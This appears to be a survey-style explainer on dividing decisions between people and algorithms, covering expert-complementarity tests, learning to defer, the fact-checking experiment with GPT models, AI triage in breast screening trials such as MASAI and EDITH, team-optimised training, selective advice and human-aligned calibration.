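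The next step is to show people the advice and record four things for each case: the person's first answer, the algorithm's answer, the final decision and the true outcome. g and b can be calculated directly from these records. The people tested should be the staff who will use the system. Each should have their own table where there is enough data, because pooling people with different thresholds hides their skill. Selective labels are also a problem here, since a court could fill in the table only for defendants it released.

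Pilots need to be larger than one might expect, because only disagreements provide information about overrides. In the example with a joint score of 89, the gain over the algorithm is 10 − 6 = 4 cases in 100, with a margin of error of about ±8. A hospital would need nearly 800 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. It would need more if a few clinicians judged all the cases, because decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar.

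### Testing whether experts know something extra

An expert who is less accurate than an algorithm may still have information that the algorithm lacks. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for such information among cases that are indistinguishable to the algorithm. Suppose 200 patients have the same recorded details, so a model gives each of them a 20% risk of serious bleeding. Doctors are worried about 50 of them, and 20 of those go on to bleed. Of the other 150, 20 also bleed. The risk is 40% in the first group and 13% in the second, so the doctors must be picking up on something that isn't in the records.

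A gap like this could be luck. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes a statistical test that pairs patients with matching records and swaps the doctors' judgements within randomly chosen pairs. If the real judgements are more accurate than almost all of the swapped versions, luck is a poor explanation. The paper applied the test to emergency physicians treating gastrointestinal bleeding and found that they used information missing from a common risk score. Alur and colleagues found that human judgement could improve predictions for some groups of cases even where the algorithm was better overall. These groups could be identified in advance, so an institution could use them to decide which cases to send to staff.

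The test is harder to interpret when experts act on what they know. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapted it to college advisers, who learn about students' struggles in meetings that aren't recorded in administrative data. It tests whether the advisers' interventions are related to students' later grades and persistence, after accounting for all the data available to an algorithm. But the help may change the grades, so a relationship is necessary but not sufficient to show that the help was well targeted.

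Passing the test also doesn't show that the extra knowledge is worth much. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes measuring the most that new information could improve on existing decisions if used perfectly. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that consulting a person adds value only in cases where their information would change the action.

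The 200 patients with a 20% risk show the difference. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for treatment is 10%. Both groups are above it, so the hospital should treat everyone, and paying the doctors to review these cases would not change any decisions. If a miss is only three times as bad, the threshold is 25%. Without the doctors, the hospital would treat nobody, and the 40 misses would do as much harm as 120 false alarms. With them, it would treat the 50 patients they were worried about, and the 30 false alarms and 20 remaining misses would together do as much harm as 90 false alarms. The doctors know the same amount in both situations, but their knowledge only improves decisions at the higher threshold.

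## Deciding who handles which case

An institution that knows which cases its staff judge better than an algorithm can send them those cases and spend less of their time on the others. Fraud analysts can't look at thousands of purchases a day, and radiologists who read screening mammograms (breast X-rays) spend most of their time on images of healthy women. In both jobs, an algorithm can help decide how much human attention each case gets.

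Four arrangements are common.

| Arrangement | What the algorithm does | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on every case | Shows a score or recommendation | Decide every case | A judge who sees a bail score |
| Deferral | Decides the cases where its answer is most reliable | Decide the rest | Fraud checks on online purchases |
| Triage | Sorts cases by risk | Decide every case, with more people or time for risky ones | Mammograms that go to one radiologist or two |
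| Second reader | Replaces one of two human readers | One person reads each case, and others settle disagreements | Mammograms read by a radiologist and an algorithm |

Of these, only deferral leaves some cases without any human decision. Rules on solely automated decisions, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, may apply to those cases.

### Learning to defer

The simplest way to defer is to give a person the cases in which the model's confidence is lowest. This rule ignores how well the person will do, as Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*. Suppose a bank's model is right about 60% of overseas purchases and 85% of large domestic ones, while its fraud analyst is right about 60% and 97%. On average, the bank would make 12 fewer mistakes if she reviewed 100 large domestic purchases, but no fewer if she reviewed 100 overseas ones. The rule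 would send her the overseas purchases.

Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, takes the person's errors into account during training. For each training case i, let s_i be 1 if the system passes the case to the person and 0 if the model keeps it. Let M_i be the model's loss on the case, P_i the person's loss, and c a fixed cost for using the person's time. Training tries to minimise the total

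Σ [(1 − s_i) × M_i + s_i × (P_i + c)].

The system should therefore hand a case to the person when the model's expected loss is greater than the person's expected loss plus c. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1 and each review as a loss of 0.05, the bank's model should keep the overseas purchases, since 0.40 is less than 0.40 + 0.05. It should hand over the large domestic ones, since 0.15 is more than 0.03 + 0.05.

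This total is hard to minimise directly. Models usually learn through many small adjustments, each in the direction that reduces the loss. But the model either passes a case on or keeps it, and an answer is either right or wrong, so a small adjustment usually leaves the total unchanged and doesn't show which direction would reduce it. Madras and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no choice with a probability of passing the case on, and trained two neural networks together, one to classify cases and one to choose who decides.

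They also scored the model with cross-entropy, a smooth loss that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability, but counted the person's errors as 0 or 1, so the two losses weren't on the same scale. A calibrated model that is 60% sure of each yes-or-no answer has an average cross-entropy of about 0.67, while a person who is right 60% of the time has an average loss of 0.40. The formula could therefore pass cases to somebody no more accurate than the model, even at a substantial cost per review. Mozannar and Sontag addressed this in 2020 with a "consistent" surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that leads to the right deferral rule if there is enough data.

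### What learning to defer demands

Even with a good loss function, few institutions have the data, because the method needs a human decision on every training case, as Leitão and colleagues point out. Fraud analysts might review only 5% of purchases, usually the ones that were difficult for an earlier model. Their record on this 5% is a poor guide to how they would do on the rest. The same gap appears once the new system is running, because nobody reviews the cases the model handles. A bank could fill it by sending analysts a random sample of those cases, though this would use some of the time deferral was meant to save.

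The data problem is worse when a team has several members with different strengths. One published method needs every analyst's decision on every case, so a team of ten collecting this data would get through only a tenth as many cases.

The basic method also ignores limits on workload, because it considers one case at a time. If one analyst is better than her colleagues at everything, it sends her every purchase it defers. The bank would do better to give her the hardest ones and share out the rest. Raising c reduces the average number of deferrals, but it doesn't help on a day when twice as many suspicious purchases arrive or half the team is ill.

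Human behaviour also has to stay reasonably stable. The records go out of date as analysts learn and change their habits and fraudsters respond to what the bank catches. Selective labels are another problem, because nobody finds out whether a declined purchase was fraudulent. Leitão and colleagues cite evidence that deferral can worsen existing biases, so a bank would need to compare error rates across customer groups for the decisions that analysts and the algorithm make together.

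Joint training can also produce a model that performs poorly on the cases it passes to analysts. Its scores are then useless as advice on those cases, and it can't take over if the analysts are unavailable. Leitão and colleagues suggest training an ordinary model first, then deciding separately who should handle which case. That seems safer for most institutions, even if it gives up some accuracy in theory.

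### Comparing people and the algorithm at each level of confidence

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, take this separate approach and need much less data. They start with a calibrated algorithm that gives each case a probability x of being positive. They then measure V(x), the probability that a person who sees x classifies the case correctly. An algorithm deciding alone would choose the likelier answer and be right with probability max(x, 1 − x). For accuracy, the institution should therefore automate a case when

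max(x, 1 − x) > V(x),

and otherwise give it to a person.

Suppose an insurer uses this rule to decide which claims are genuine. When x is 0.9, the algorithm alone would accept the claim and be right in 90 of 100 cases. If staff who see the 90% figure are right in 84, then V(0.9) is 0.84 and the insurer should automate the decision. When x is 0.45, the algorithm would reject the claim and be right in 55 of 100 cases. If staff are right in 63, then V(0.45) is 0.63 and staff should decide.

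A perfectly rational person would never do worse than an algorithm whose assessment they could see, because they would depart from it only with good reason. Automating cases under this rule can improve accuracy only because real people depart from confident advice too often. It can still save time when it doesn't improve accuracy.

V(x) also indicates how much of the assessment to show. Suppose people are right 64% of the time when told that a case has a 40% chance of being positive, 62% when told 50%, and 66% when told 60%. With equal numbers of 40% and 60% cases, showing the exact figures gives an average accuracy of 65%. Merging the two groups and telling everyone 50% gives only 62%. Exact figures are best whenever V is convex (curves upwards), as it does here. V might curve the other way if precise advice made people stop looking at the case.

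These calculations assume that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they are given, not on how it is worded or on the mix of cases behind it. For example, "70%" must have the same effect whether every case has a 70% chance or half have 50% and half have 90%. If this holds, a team can measure V once, while showing people the algorithm's exact assessments, and use it to predict the accuracy of many other arrangements. The assumption is unlikely to hold exactly if the cases that are easy for people are also easy for the algorithm.

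The rule above weights misses and false alarms equally, but Agarwal and colleagues note that their method works for other goals. If a miss carries a loss of 9 and a false alarm a loss of 1, an algorithm deciding alone has an expected loss equal to the smaller of 9x and 1 − x, where x is the risk. That is 0.09 at a risk of 1%, 0.9 at 10% and 0.5 at 50%. A person has the most room to improve on the algorithm around 10%, the threshold for acting, so a hospital would do better to send its staff the cases nearest to 10% than those nearest to 50%.

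### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested their method by asking American adults, recruited online, whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. About 65% of the statements were true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents per correct answer plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. The algorithm was GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI language model, and it had no web access. The researchers calibrated its scores by checking how often statements with similar scores were true.

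In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw GPT-4o's assessment. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4o alone (73.3%), but people and GPT-4o did well on different statements. When GPT-4o gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better copying it. They spent about 40% less time on statements GPT-4o rated certainly true than on those it rated 50%.

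The researchers used these results to design five policies and predict how accurate each would be. That September, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each policy.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without an assessment | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the exact assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three ratings | 73.2% | 72.5% |
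| GPT-4o decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its assessments | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its assessments | 75.1% | 74.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy. People without an assessment did slightly better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for GPT-4o were also a little easier for them. This breaks the assumption about the mix of cases, but the effect was too small to change which policy performed best.

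When people had to make every decision, advice raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points, and a three-level rating worked as well as the exact figure. This is relevant to courts and other institutions that want a person to make every decision. But letting GPT-4o decide the cases where its confidence was high raised accuracy by another 2.6 points. People still contributed, since the best policy was 1.6 points more accurate than GPT-4o alone.

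When GPT-4o decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its assessments of the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The remaining assessments were all fairly close to 50%, so they gave people little information. Hiding them also saved time, partly because the best cut-offs when they were hidden automated slightly more cases. Averaged over all statements, people spent about 16 seconds on each when the assessments were hidden and 20 seconds when they were shown, compared with 45 seconds when they decided everything with advice.

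More elaborate ways of combining the two would have improved accuracy very little. Agarwal and colleagues built a statistical classifier that used both GPT-4o's assessment and each person's own answer, and estimated its accuracy at 75.3%. The best of the five policies reached 74.9% just by dividing up the cases.

Participants departed from good advice mainly because they were overconfident. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to weigh GPT-4o's advice properly would have added only 0.1. An earlier study of radiologists found the opposite pattern, so hospital staff may not behave like these participants.

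The experiment also showed that records of unaided decisions can mislead planners. On the statements that GPT-4o rated least likely to be true, people were right 61% of the time if they hadn't seen the rating and 73% if they had. People's accuracy can also change with the mix of cases, though many plans for deferral treat it as fixed. Suppose GPT-4o automatically labelled statements as true when it gave them more than a 58% chance, and people judged the rest without seeing its assessments. Planners using records of unaided decisions would expect people to get 61.2% of the rest right. The V(x) method predicts 65.3%, because people would become more suspicious if they knew that the statements most likely to be true had been removed. The researchers didn't test that policy directly.

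The participants were non-experts checking facts for 35 cents an answer, and their mistakes harmed nobody. The method should transfer to high-stakes work such as child protection more easily than the cut-offs of 33% and 69%. An institution whose staff already see an algorithm's exact scores could estimate V from its own records if it knows the right answer for enough cases. Selective labels would make this hard in a bail court.

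### What a stronger model changes

In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026. They ran the new model on 5,000 of the statements and combined its assessments with the V they had measured in 2024.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
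| People decide everything and see its assessments | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its assessments | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases left to people under the best policy | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People would still decide roughly one statement in seven, but they would improve overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Most of their cases would be close to the cut-offs, where people and the model are about equally accurate. An institution that pays its reviewers might reasonably decide that the gain isn't worth the money.

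Requiring a human decision in every case also becomes harder to justify on accuracy grounds. People who saw GPT-4o's assessments would do slightly better than the model alone, while those who saw GPT-5.6 Sol's would do 3.4 points worse than that model alone. An institution may still owe people a human decision, as with sentencing, but it would have to accept more errors.

These estimates depend on people reacting to a 90% from GPT-5.6 Sol exactly as they reacted to a 90% from GPT-4o. Nobody tested this with new participants. People who knew that a model was much better might follow it more closely, which would raise V(x) and leave more cases to people. Part of the drop in the human share comes from a change in method. The researchers calculated GPT-4o's original scores from its probabilities for the words "true" and "false", but they had to ask GPT-5.6 Sol to state a probability. When both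 models stated a probability and neither used web search, the human share fell from 33.2% with GPT-4o to 14.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Errors in the answer key also matter more as models improve. The researchers checked 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent mistakes and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. The model is probably more accurate than the measured 86.4%, and it is harder to say how much accuracy people would add, because some of their apparent corrections would only be agreement with a faulty official answer.

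### Using a score to set the number of readers

Researchers have tested triage on real patients in breast screening. Yao and Chae (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that some European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram independently. This improves detection but doubles the work, and the vast majority of women screened have no cancer.

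The Swedish MASAI trial used an AI system to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. The system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scoring 10 went to two. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% went to one radiologist. The radiologists could see the score, and for examinations scoring 8 or more the system also marked suspicious areas on the images.

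Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The readers missed some of these cancers at screening. Counting interval cancers is a tougher test than counting the cancers found at screening, because a programme can raise its detection rate by finding slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm.

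| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rates correspond to roughly 82 women in the group screened with AI and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial tested whether the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than without it. The estimated ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was below 1.20, so the arrangement met that standard, but the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

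The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031) and came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The 80.5% sensitivity is the 6.4 cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those 6.4 and the 1.55 that appeared later. Sensitivity measured this way would also rise if the extra cancers were harmless. That explanation is less likely because the improvement was in invasive cancers and not in those still confined to where they started, but it remains possible.

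The arrangement also reduced the number of readings by 44% without a detectable loss of accuracy, which is strong evidence for triage in this setting.

### What MASAI cannot show

MASAI compared two complete arrangements, with no group whose mammograms were read by a single radiologist without AI or by AI alone. Its results therefore can't show when the radiologist and the AI would each have been right or wrong on their own, which a test of complementarity requires. The AI might have done just as well by itself, or one unaided radiologist might have done nearly as well as two.

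The trial also can't separate the effects of the AI's two uses. The extra cancers may have been found because of the marks on the images, because radiologists looked harder at examinations with high scores, or because they had fewer mammograms to read. If most were found because of the marks, a hospital that used the score only to assign readers could find fewer extra cancers than the trial's radiologists did.

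None of this matters much to a health service deciding whether to replace its current practice with this arrangement. It matters more when the AI improves, because the trial gives little guidance on whether to respond with fewer readings, different cut-offs or no change.

### Comparing several arrangements on the same women

A trial can usually test only one or two arrangements. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 by combining live use of an AI system with simulation. The study, called GEMINI, covered 10,889 women in the Grampian region of Scotland. Two radiologists or other trained readers read each mammogram as usual, without seeing the AI's results. If only the AI flagged a woman to be recalled for more tests, human reviewers looked at the images again.

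This table shows four of the arrangements, each compared with ordinary double reading.

| Use of AI | Cancers found | Women recalled | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra check on women the readers had cleared (live) | 11 more | 11.3% more | 6% more |
| Second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader (simulated) | 1 fewer | 5.8% fewer | 44% fewer |
| Second reader only when it agreed that a woman was clear (simulated) | No change | 12.2% fewer | 37% fewer |
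| Second reader for women it agreed were clear, plus the extra check (part live, part simulated) | 11 more | 0.8% fewer | Up to 31% fewer |

The readers had found 106 cancers by themselves, so another 11 is an increase of 10.4%. Finding them took 1,345 additional reviews, most of which lasted less than 30 seconds, and 55 recalls. A service with long waits for follow-up tests might prefer the arrangement that reduces recalls by 12.2%, while one that wants to find as many cancers as possible could spend the time saved on the extra checks.

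The simulated savings assume that radiologists would read mammograms the same way if AI were the second reader. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that they may not. A radiologist who knows that no colleague will check a mammogram may read it more carefully, or less carefully because the AI will check it. The fact-checking experiment found that people changed both their effort and their answers when they saw an assessment, so the risk is real. MASAI avoids this problem because its results reflect how radiologists responded to the AI.

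The figures also leave out about a tenth of the mammograms that the researchers sent to the AI, because they fell outside its intended use and it could not read them. The savings across a whole screening programme would therefore be smaller.

In ScreenTrustCAD, a separate Swedish study, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. This supports using AI as a second reader in live screening, though the gains in all these studies depend on the AI system and its settings.

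Under a more radical arrangement, no radiologist would read the lowest-risk mammograms. Yao and Chae describe a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations, which estimated that AI triage could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. The AI might have offset these misses by catching some interval cancers. The study used stored images, so a health service would need a live trial before leaving any woman's mammogram to AI alone.

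### The English screening trial

EDITH, a £10 million trial that launched in England on 23 November 2026, will provide the most direct comparison between triage and the use of AI as a second reader. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), gives a planned enrolment of 660,000 women at about 30 centres.

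The trial randomly assigns whole clinic days to one of three arrangements. On some days, two experts read each mammogram without AI. On others, one expert reads it and the AI then looks for cancers that the expert may have missed. On the remaining days, the AI first rates the risk in each mammogram, then sends it to one expert if the risk looks low and two if it looks high. The experts can see its rating, as in MASAI. Disagreements over whether to recall a woman go to a further expert or a panel, and so does every mammogram that the AI scores very high.

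Each AI arrangement has to find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than ordinary double reading, while recalling no more than two extra women per 1,000. The main analysis will come before the interval cancer results, which need more than three years of follow-up or a second round of screening.

At least one expert will still read every mammogram, which limits how much time the service can save. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, welcomed the trial but warned that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

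EDITH will also provide some of the evidence missing from MASAI. Each centre will use one AI tool, chosen at random from those approved for the trial. Near the end, the researchers will run the competing tools on stored mammograms from the trial to measure each one's accuracy. This should show how well the AI does without a radiologist. But like MASAI, EDITH has no group in which a single expert reads the mammograms without AI.

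## Training an algorithm for the people who will use it

Dividing cases between people and an algorithm mostly leaves the algorithm unchanged. A team can also train the algorithm to improve the decisions it and its users make together, instead of its own predictions. The resulting model may score worse on test data.

Suppose a person is right on 85% of cases of every kind. Model A is right on 90%, but gives no sign of which answers are likely to be wrong. Model B is right on only 88%. However, it is confident about 70% of cases and right on 99% of those, while on the rest it is right about 62% of the time. If the person accepts B's confident answers and decides the other cases, the joint system is right on

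0.70 × 99% + 0.30 × 85% = 94.8%.

With model A, the person can't tell which cases to take over, so each case they take has an 85% chance of being decided correctly instead of 90%. Together they can never be more than 90% accurate, and the person does better working with the less accurate model.

Model A is an extreme case, since most models give some indication of their confidence. The practical question is how much a team gains when its model is trained for the people who will use it.

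### Training for the team's payoff

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, propose training a model directly on the payoff to the team. Their user sees the model's answer and its confidence, then either accepts the answer or ignores it and solves the case alone. (In learning to defer, the system makes that choice.) The payoff has four terms:

- A correct decision earns 1.
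- A wrong decision costs β.
- Solving a case costs λ in time and effort, while accepting an answer costs nothing.
- When the person solves a case, they are right with probability a.

A rational person who trusts the model's confidence will accept an answer when that confidence is at least a − λ / (1 + β). If the person accepts the answer, the expected payoff is (1 + β)q − β, where q is the probability the model gives to the true answer. If the person solves the case instead, the expected payoff is (1 + β)a − β − λ. In the example above, if β is 1 and λ is 0.1, the person should accept answers with at least 80% confidence. The payoff per case is then 0.80 with Model A and about 0.87 with Model B.

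This payoff is hard to optimise. The model's output doesn't appear in the formula for cases the person solves, so small adjustments to the model don't change the payoff there and give no indication of how to improve it. Models with random starting values were unsure about most cases and never improved. Bansal and colleagues avoided this by starting from the most accurate model and adjusting it.

They tested the method on two artificial datasets and four real ones, which covered German credit, American credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The main test assumed a person who is always right but whose solving a case reduces the payoff by 0.5. For simple linear models, the expected payoff rose by 0.066 on hospital deaths and by 0.015 or less on the other real datasets. The hospital model's accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points. The credit-risk model's accuracy fell by about 25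 points because training left it with low confidence on every case, so the person had to solve them all.

These gains largely disappear when the payoff is calculated from actual right and wrong decisions. By that measure, the new training lowered the team's payoff on all four real datasets. The expected payoff is calculated from the model's own probabilities, so it can rise when the model becomes more confident in answers the person would have accepted anyway. On credit risk, the original model had produced an actual payoff of 0.575, compared with 0.5 for the person alone, and the new training eliminated that advantage.

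To check whether poor optimisation caused the mismatch, Bansal and colleagues cut each real dataset to two features and searched exhaustively for the best linear model, but the mismatch remained. Searching instead for the best actual payoff gained less than 0.01 on the hospital death and reoffending datasets, and lost a little on the two credit datasets.

The expected gains also shrank on most datasets as the penalty for mistakes, β, increased. For predicting hospital deaths, they fell from 0.066 to 0.008 when β rose from 1 to 3, and to zero when it rose to 5. This is discouraging for high-stakes work, where β is large. The tests also used only simulated users. Bansal and colleagues warn that accepting every confident answer, as these users were assumed to do, could be dangerous in practice because a person who does so will not notice when the model fails in an unexpected way.

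### Recommendations designed around people's responses

A recommendation affects the outcome only if it changes somebody's decision. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) therefore ask whether a recommendation helps in the cases where it would change a person's decision. They assume that people either comply with a recommendation or decide as they would have without it, and never do the opposite out of defiance.

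They tested this idea in an online hiring game with 1,083 participants. Each participant decided whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants, some good and some bad, and could win $2 if a randomly chosen decision was correct. The participant saw the job an applicant wanted, and the algorithm saw only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. Either piece of information alone was enough to get 76% of decisions right.

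The obvious algorithm recommends hiring every type in which at least half the applicants are good, which is every type except A. But participants didn't need help with engineers. Most type E applicants were good overall, but most type E applicants in sales and communications were bad. The "complementary" algorithm left engineers out of its calculations, so it recommended rejecting type E. Two other versions made no recommendation on types B and C, where participants could do better by judging by the job.

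| Algorithm | Recommends hiring | Recommends rejecting | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 69.5% |
| Predictive | B, C, D, E | A | 76.2% |
| Complementary | B, C, D | A, E | 81.6% |
| Triage | D, E | A | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | D | A, E | 80.1% |

The complementary algorithm led to better decisions than the predictive one because participants overrode it sensibly. If they had always followed its recommendations, they would have been right 72% of the time, compared with 76% for the predictive algorithm. Instead, they departed from its recommendations in 25.6% of cases, mostly to hire engineers, and did better than both unaided participants and the best algorithm working alone. A perfectly rational participant would have done best with complementary triage, but real participants did at least as well with the simpler version.

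The game was unusually favourable to this approach because participants could look at a chart showing how job, personality and ability were related, and they read an explanation of their algorithm. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who received recommendations got at least one question about their algorithm wrong, and the differences between versions in this group were largely too noisy to interpret.

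Employers rarely have such a chart, so McLaughlin and Spiess also derive a rule that needs only records of unaided decisions and true outcomes. If hiring a bad applicant is as harmful as rejecting a good one, the basic version recommends hiring a type of applicant when most of the rejected applicants of that type were good, and rejecting a type when most of the hired ones were bad. Otherwise it makes no recommendation. The records must show how rejected applicants would have done, which brings back the problem of selective labels.

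The designer also has to guess how many times more likely people are to accept advice when their first answer was wrong than when it was right. In the hiring game, middling guesses lead to the predictive algorithm. The published figures imply that only a guess of about four or more would lead to the complementary one. Records of unaided decisions can't show which guess is correct, because nobody in them received advice.

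### Withholding advice that is unlikely to help

Contradictory advice takes up an expert's time even if they reject it. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, count this cost in training. In their setting, an expert makes a yes-or-no judgement first and the algorithm may then disagree. Suppose the expert would accept the advice with probability p, the advice is right with probability q, every error costs 1, and considering a disagreement costs α. Accepting the advice corrects an error with probability q and creates one with probability 1 − q, so on average the advice is worth offering only if

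p × (2q − 1) > α.

With α at 0.1, advice that is 80% likely to be right is worth offering to an expert who has a 50% chance of accepting it, because its value, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, is greater than α. If the expert has only a 10% chance of accepting it, the value is 0.06 and the algorithm should withhold it.

The TeamRules system gives advice as if-then rules about a case's features. Training starts with no rules, then repeatedly adds, removes or replaces one, mostly keeping changes that reduce the team's total loss. The system estimates p from the expert's confidence and the rule's confidence, which is the share of past cases the rule got right. Training can therefore favour a few very reliable rules for an expert who is hard to persuade.

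One simulated heart specialist diagnosed 90% of men and 60% of women correctly, but was 97.5% confident in every diagnosis. TeamRules gave 65% of its advice about women, although most patients were men. The specialist was nearly twice as likely to accept its advice about women as advice from a model trained only for accuracy. In another simulation, experts were right 83% of the time and a standard model was right 78% of the time. The standard model's advice made decisions worse even without counting the experts' time, while TeamRules either helped or did little harm.

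The method doesn't always protect the expert's performance. In a simulation where a missed diagnosis was three times as bad as a false alarm, TeamRules reduced total harm but increased the number of errors by 17.6%, and it left older patients slightly worse off than the expert alone would have. Another drawback is that, because the objective accounts for whether a doctor will be persuaded, the system gives fewer warnings to more stubborn doctors. A hospital might want to send some of the withheld warnings to a colleague.

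All the experts here were simulated, but some studies of selective advice have used real people. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2023 study by Noti and Chen, which found that withholding some advice made people rely more on the advice they received, and could improve their predictions. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) tested a learned policy that chose when to show participants information as they classified images and emails. The policy helped more when participants followed the advice.

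### Calibration relative to the user's confidence

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that even a perfectly calibrated model can mislead a sensible user. For example, its estimates may be calibrated across all patients but not among those a particular doctor is worried about.

Suppose a model estimates the risk of a disease from blood tests. An abnormal test raises the estimate to 60% and also worries the doctor. When the estimate is only 40%, the doctor worries if she has noticed something at the bedside that isn't in the records.

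| Model's estimate | Doctor worried? | Patients | Have the disease | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Yes | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 40% | Yes | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| 40% | No | 60 | 8 | 13% |

The model is calibrated, since 60 of the first 100 patients and 40 of the other 100 have the disease. If the treatment is an operation that makes sense only above a 70% risk, the doctor should operate only on the 40 patients in the middle row. But a doctor who is worried about two patients will naturally be more inclined to operate on the one with the higher estimate. If she operates on the patient with a 40% estimate, she will also operate on the one with a 60% estimate. No policy that treats a higher estimate as a stronger reason to act can select only those 40 patients.

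Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a model *aligned* with its user if the actual risk never falls when the model's estimate or the user's own confidence rises and the other does not fall. They prove that with an aligned model, a user who trusts higher estimates more can still make the best possible decisions. One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, a technique from fairness research that calibrates a model separately within each of several groups, in this case levels of the user's confidence. The doctor would record her level of worry first, and the model would then show 80% for the patients in the middle row. Multicalibration requires enough past cases at every level of confidence.

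The researchers first looked for evidence in existing data on 471 Americans doing four tasks, such as dating paintings and detecting sarcasm. People with advice outperformed the model only at recognising cities, the task on which the model was best aligned. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is weak, because there were only four tasks and they differed in many other ways, so they then ran an experiment.

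*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people played a card game. Players saw 21 of the 65 cards in a pile, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red, saw a calibrated estimate from the AI and could then change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by making the visible cards more or less misleading. When players' first guesses were poor, the better-aligned groups ended up choosing the more likely colour at least 15 percentage points more often than the worst-aligned group.

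That comparison changed what players knew, which a developer usually can't do. A developer can use multicalibration, but it improved final guesses by only about 2 points. The evidence for this improvement was strong when players' first guesses were good, but weak when they were poor. The technique reduced the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, so a more thorough correction might help more.

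### When a fairer algorithm leads to less fair decisions

The user's beliefs also affect whether a change to the algorithm makes decisions fairer. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) measures unfairness as the difference in how a decision-maker treats people who differ only in a trait such as gender or race. Leaving that trait out of the algorithm's inputs eliminates this difference if the algorithm decides alone, but can increase it if a biased person makes the final decision.

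Suppose a loan officer believes that applicants from one group default 10 percentage points more often than similar applicants from another, when the true gap is 2 points. An algorithm that ignores group membership gives a single default rate for both groups. The officer can use that rate to correct their estimate of the average, but it contains no information about the gap, so they still treat the groups as 10 points apart. Separate rates would move the officer's estimate of the gap towards 2. Gillis and colleagues prove that, with enough data, separate rates reduce the perceived gap in this way whenever the person overestimates a real gap and is open to evidence. They also make the officer's decisions more accurate.

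In their experiment, 1,241 people predicted other people's scores on a maths test, with the help of average scores for similar test-takers. When the averages combined men and women, participants predicted that men would do better overall, although women had done better. When men and women had separate averages, the predicted gap was close to zero.

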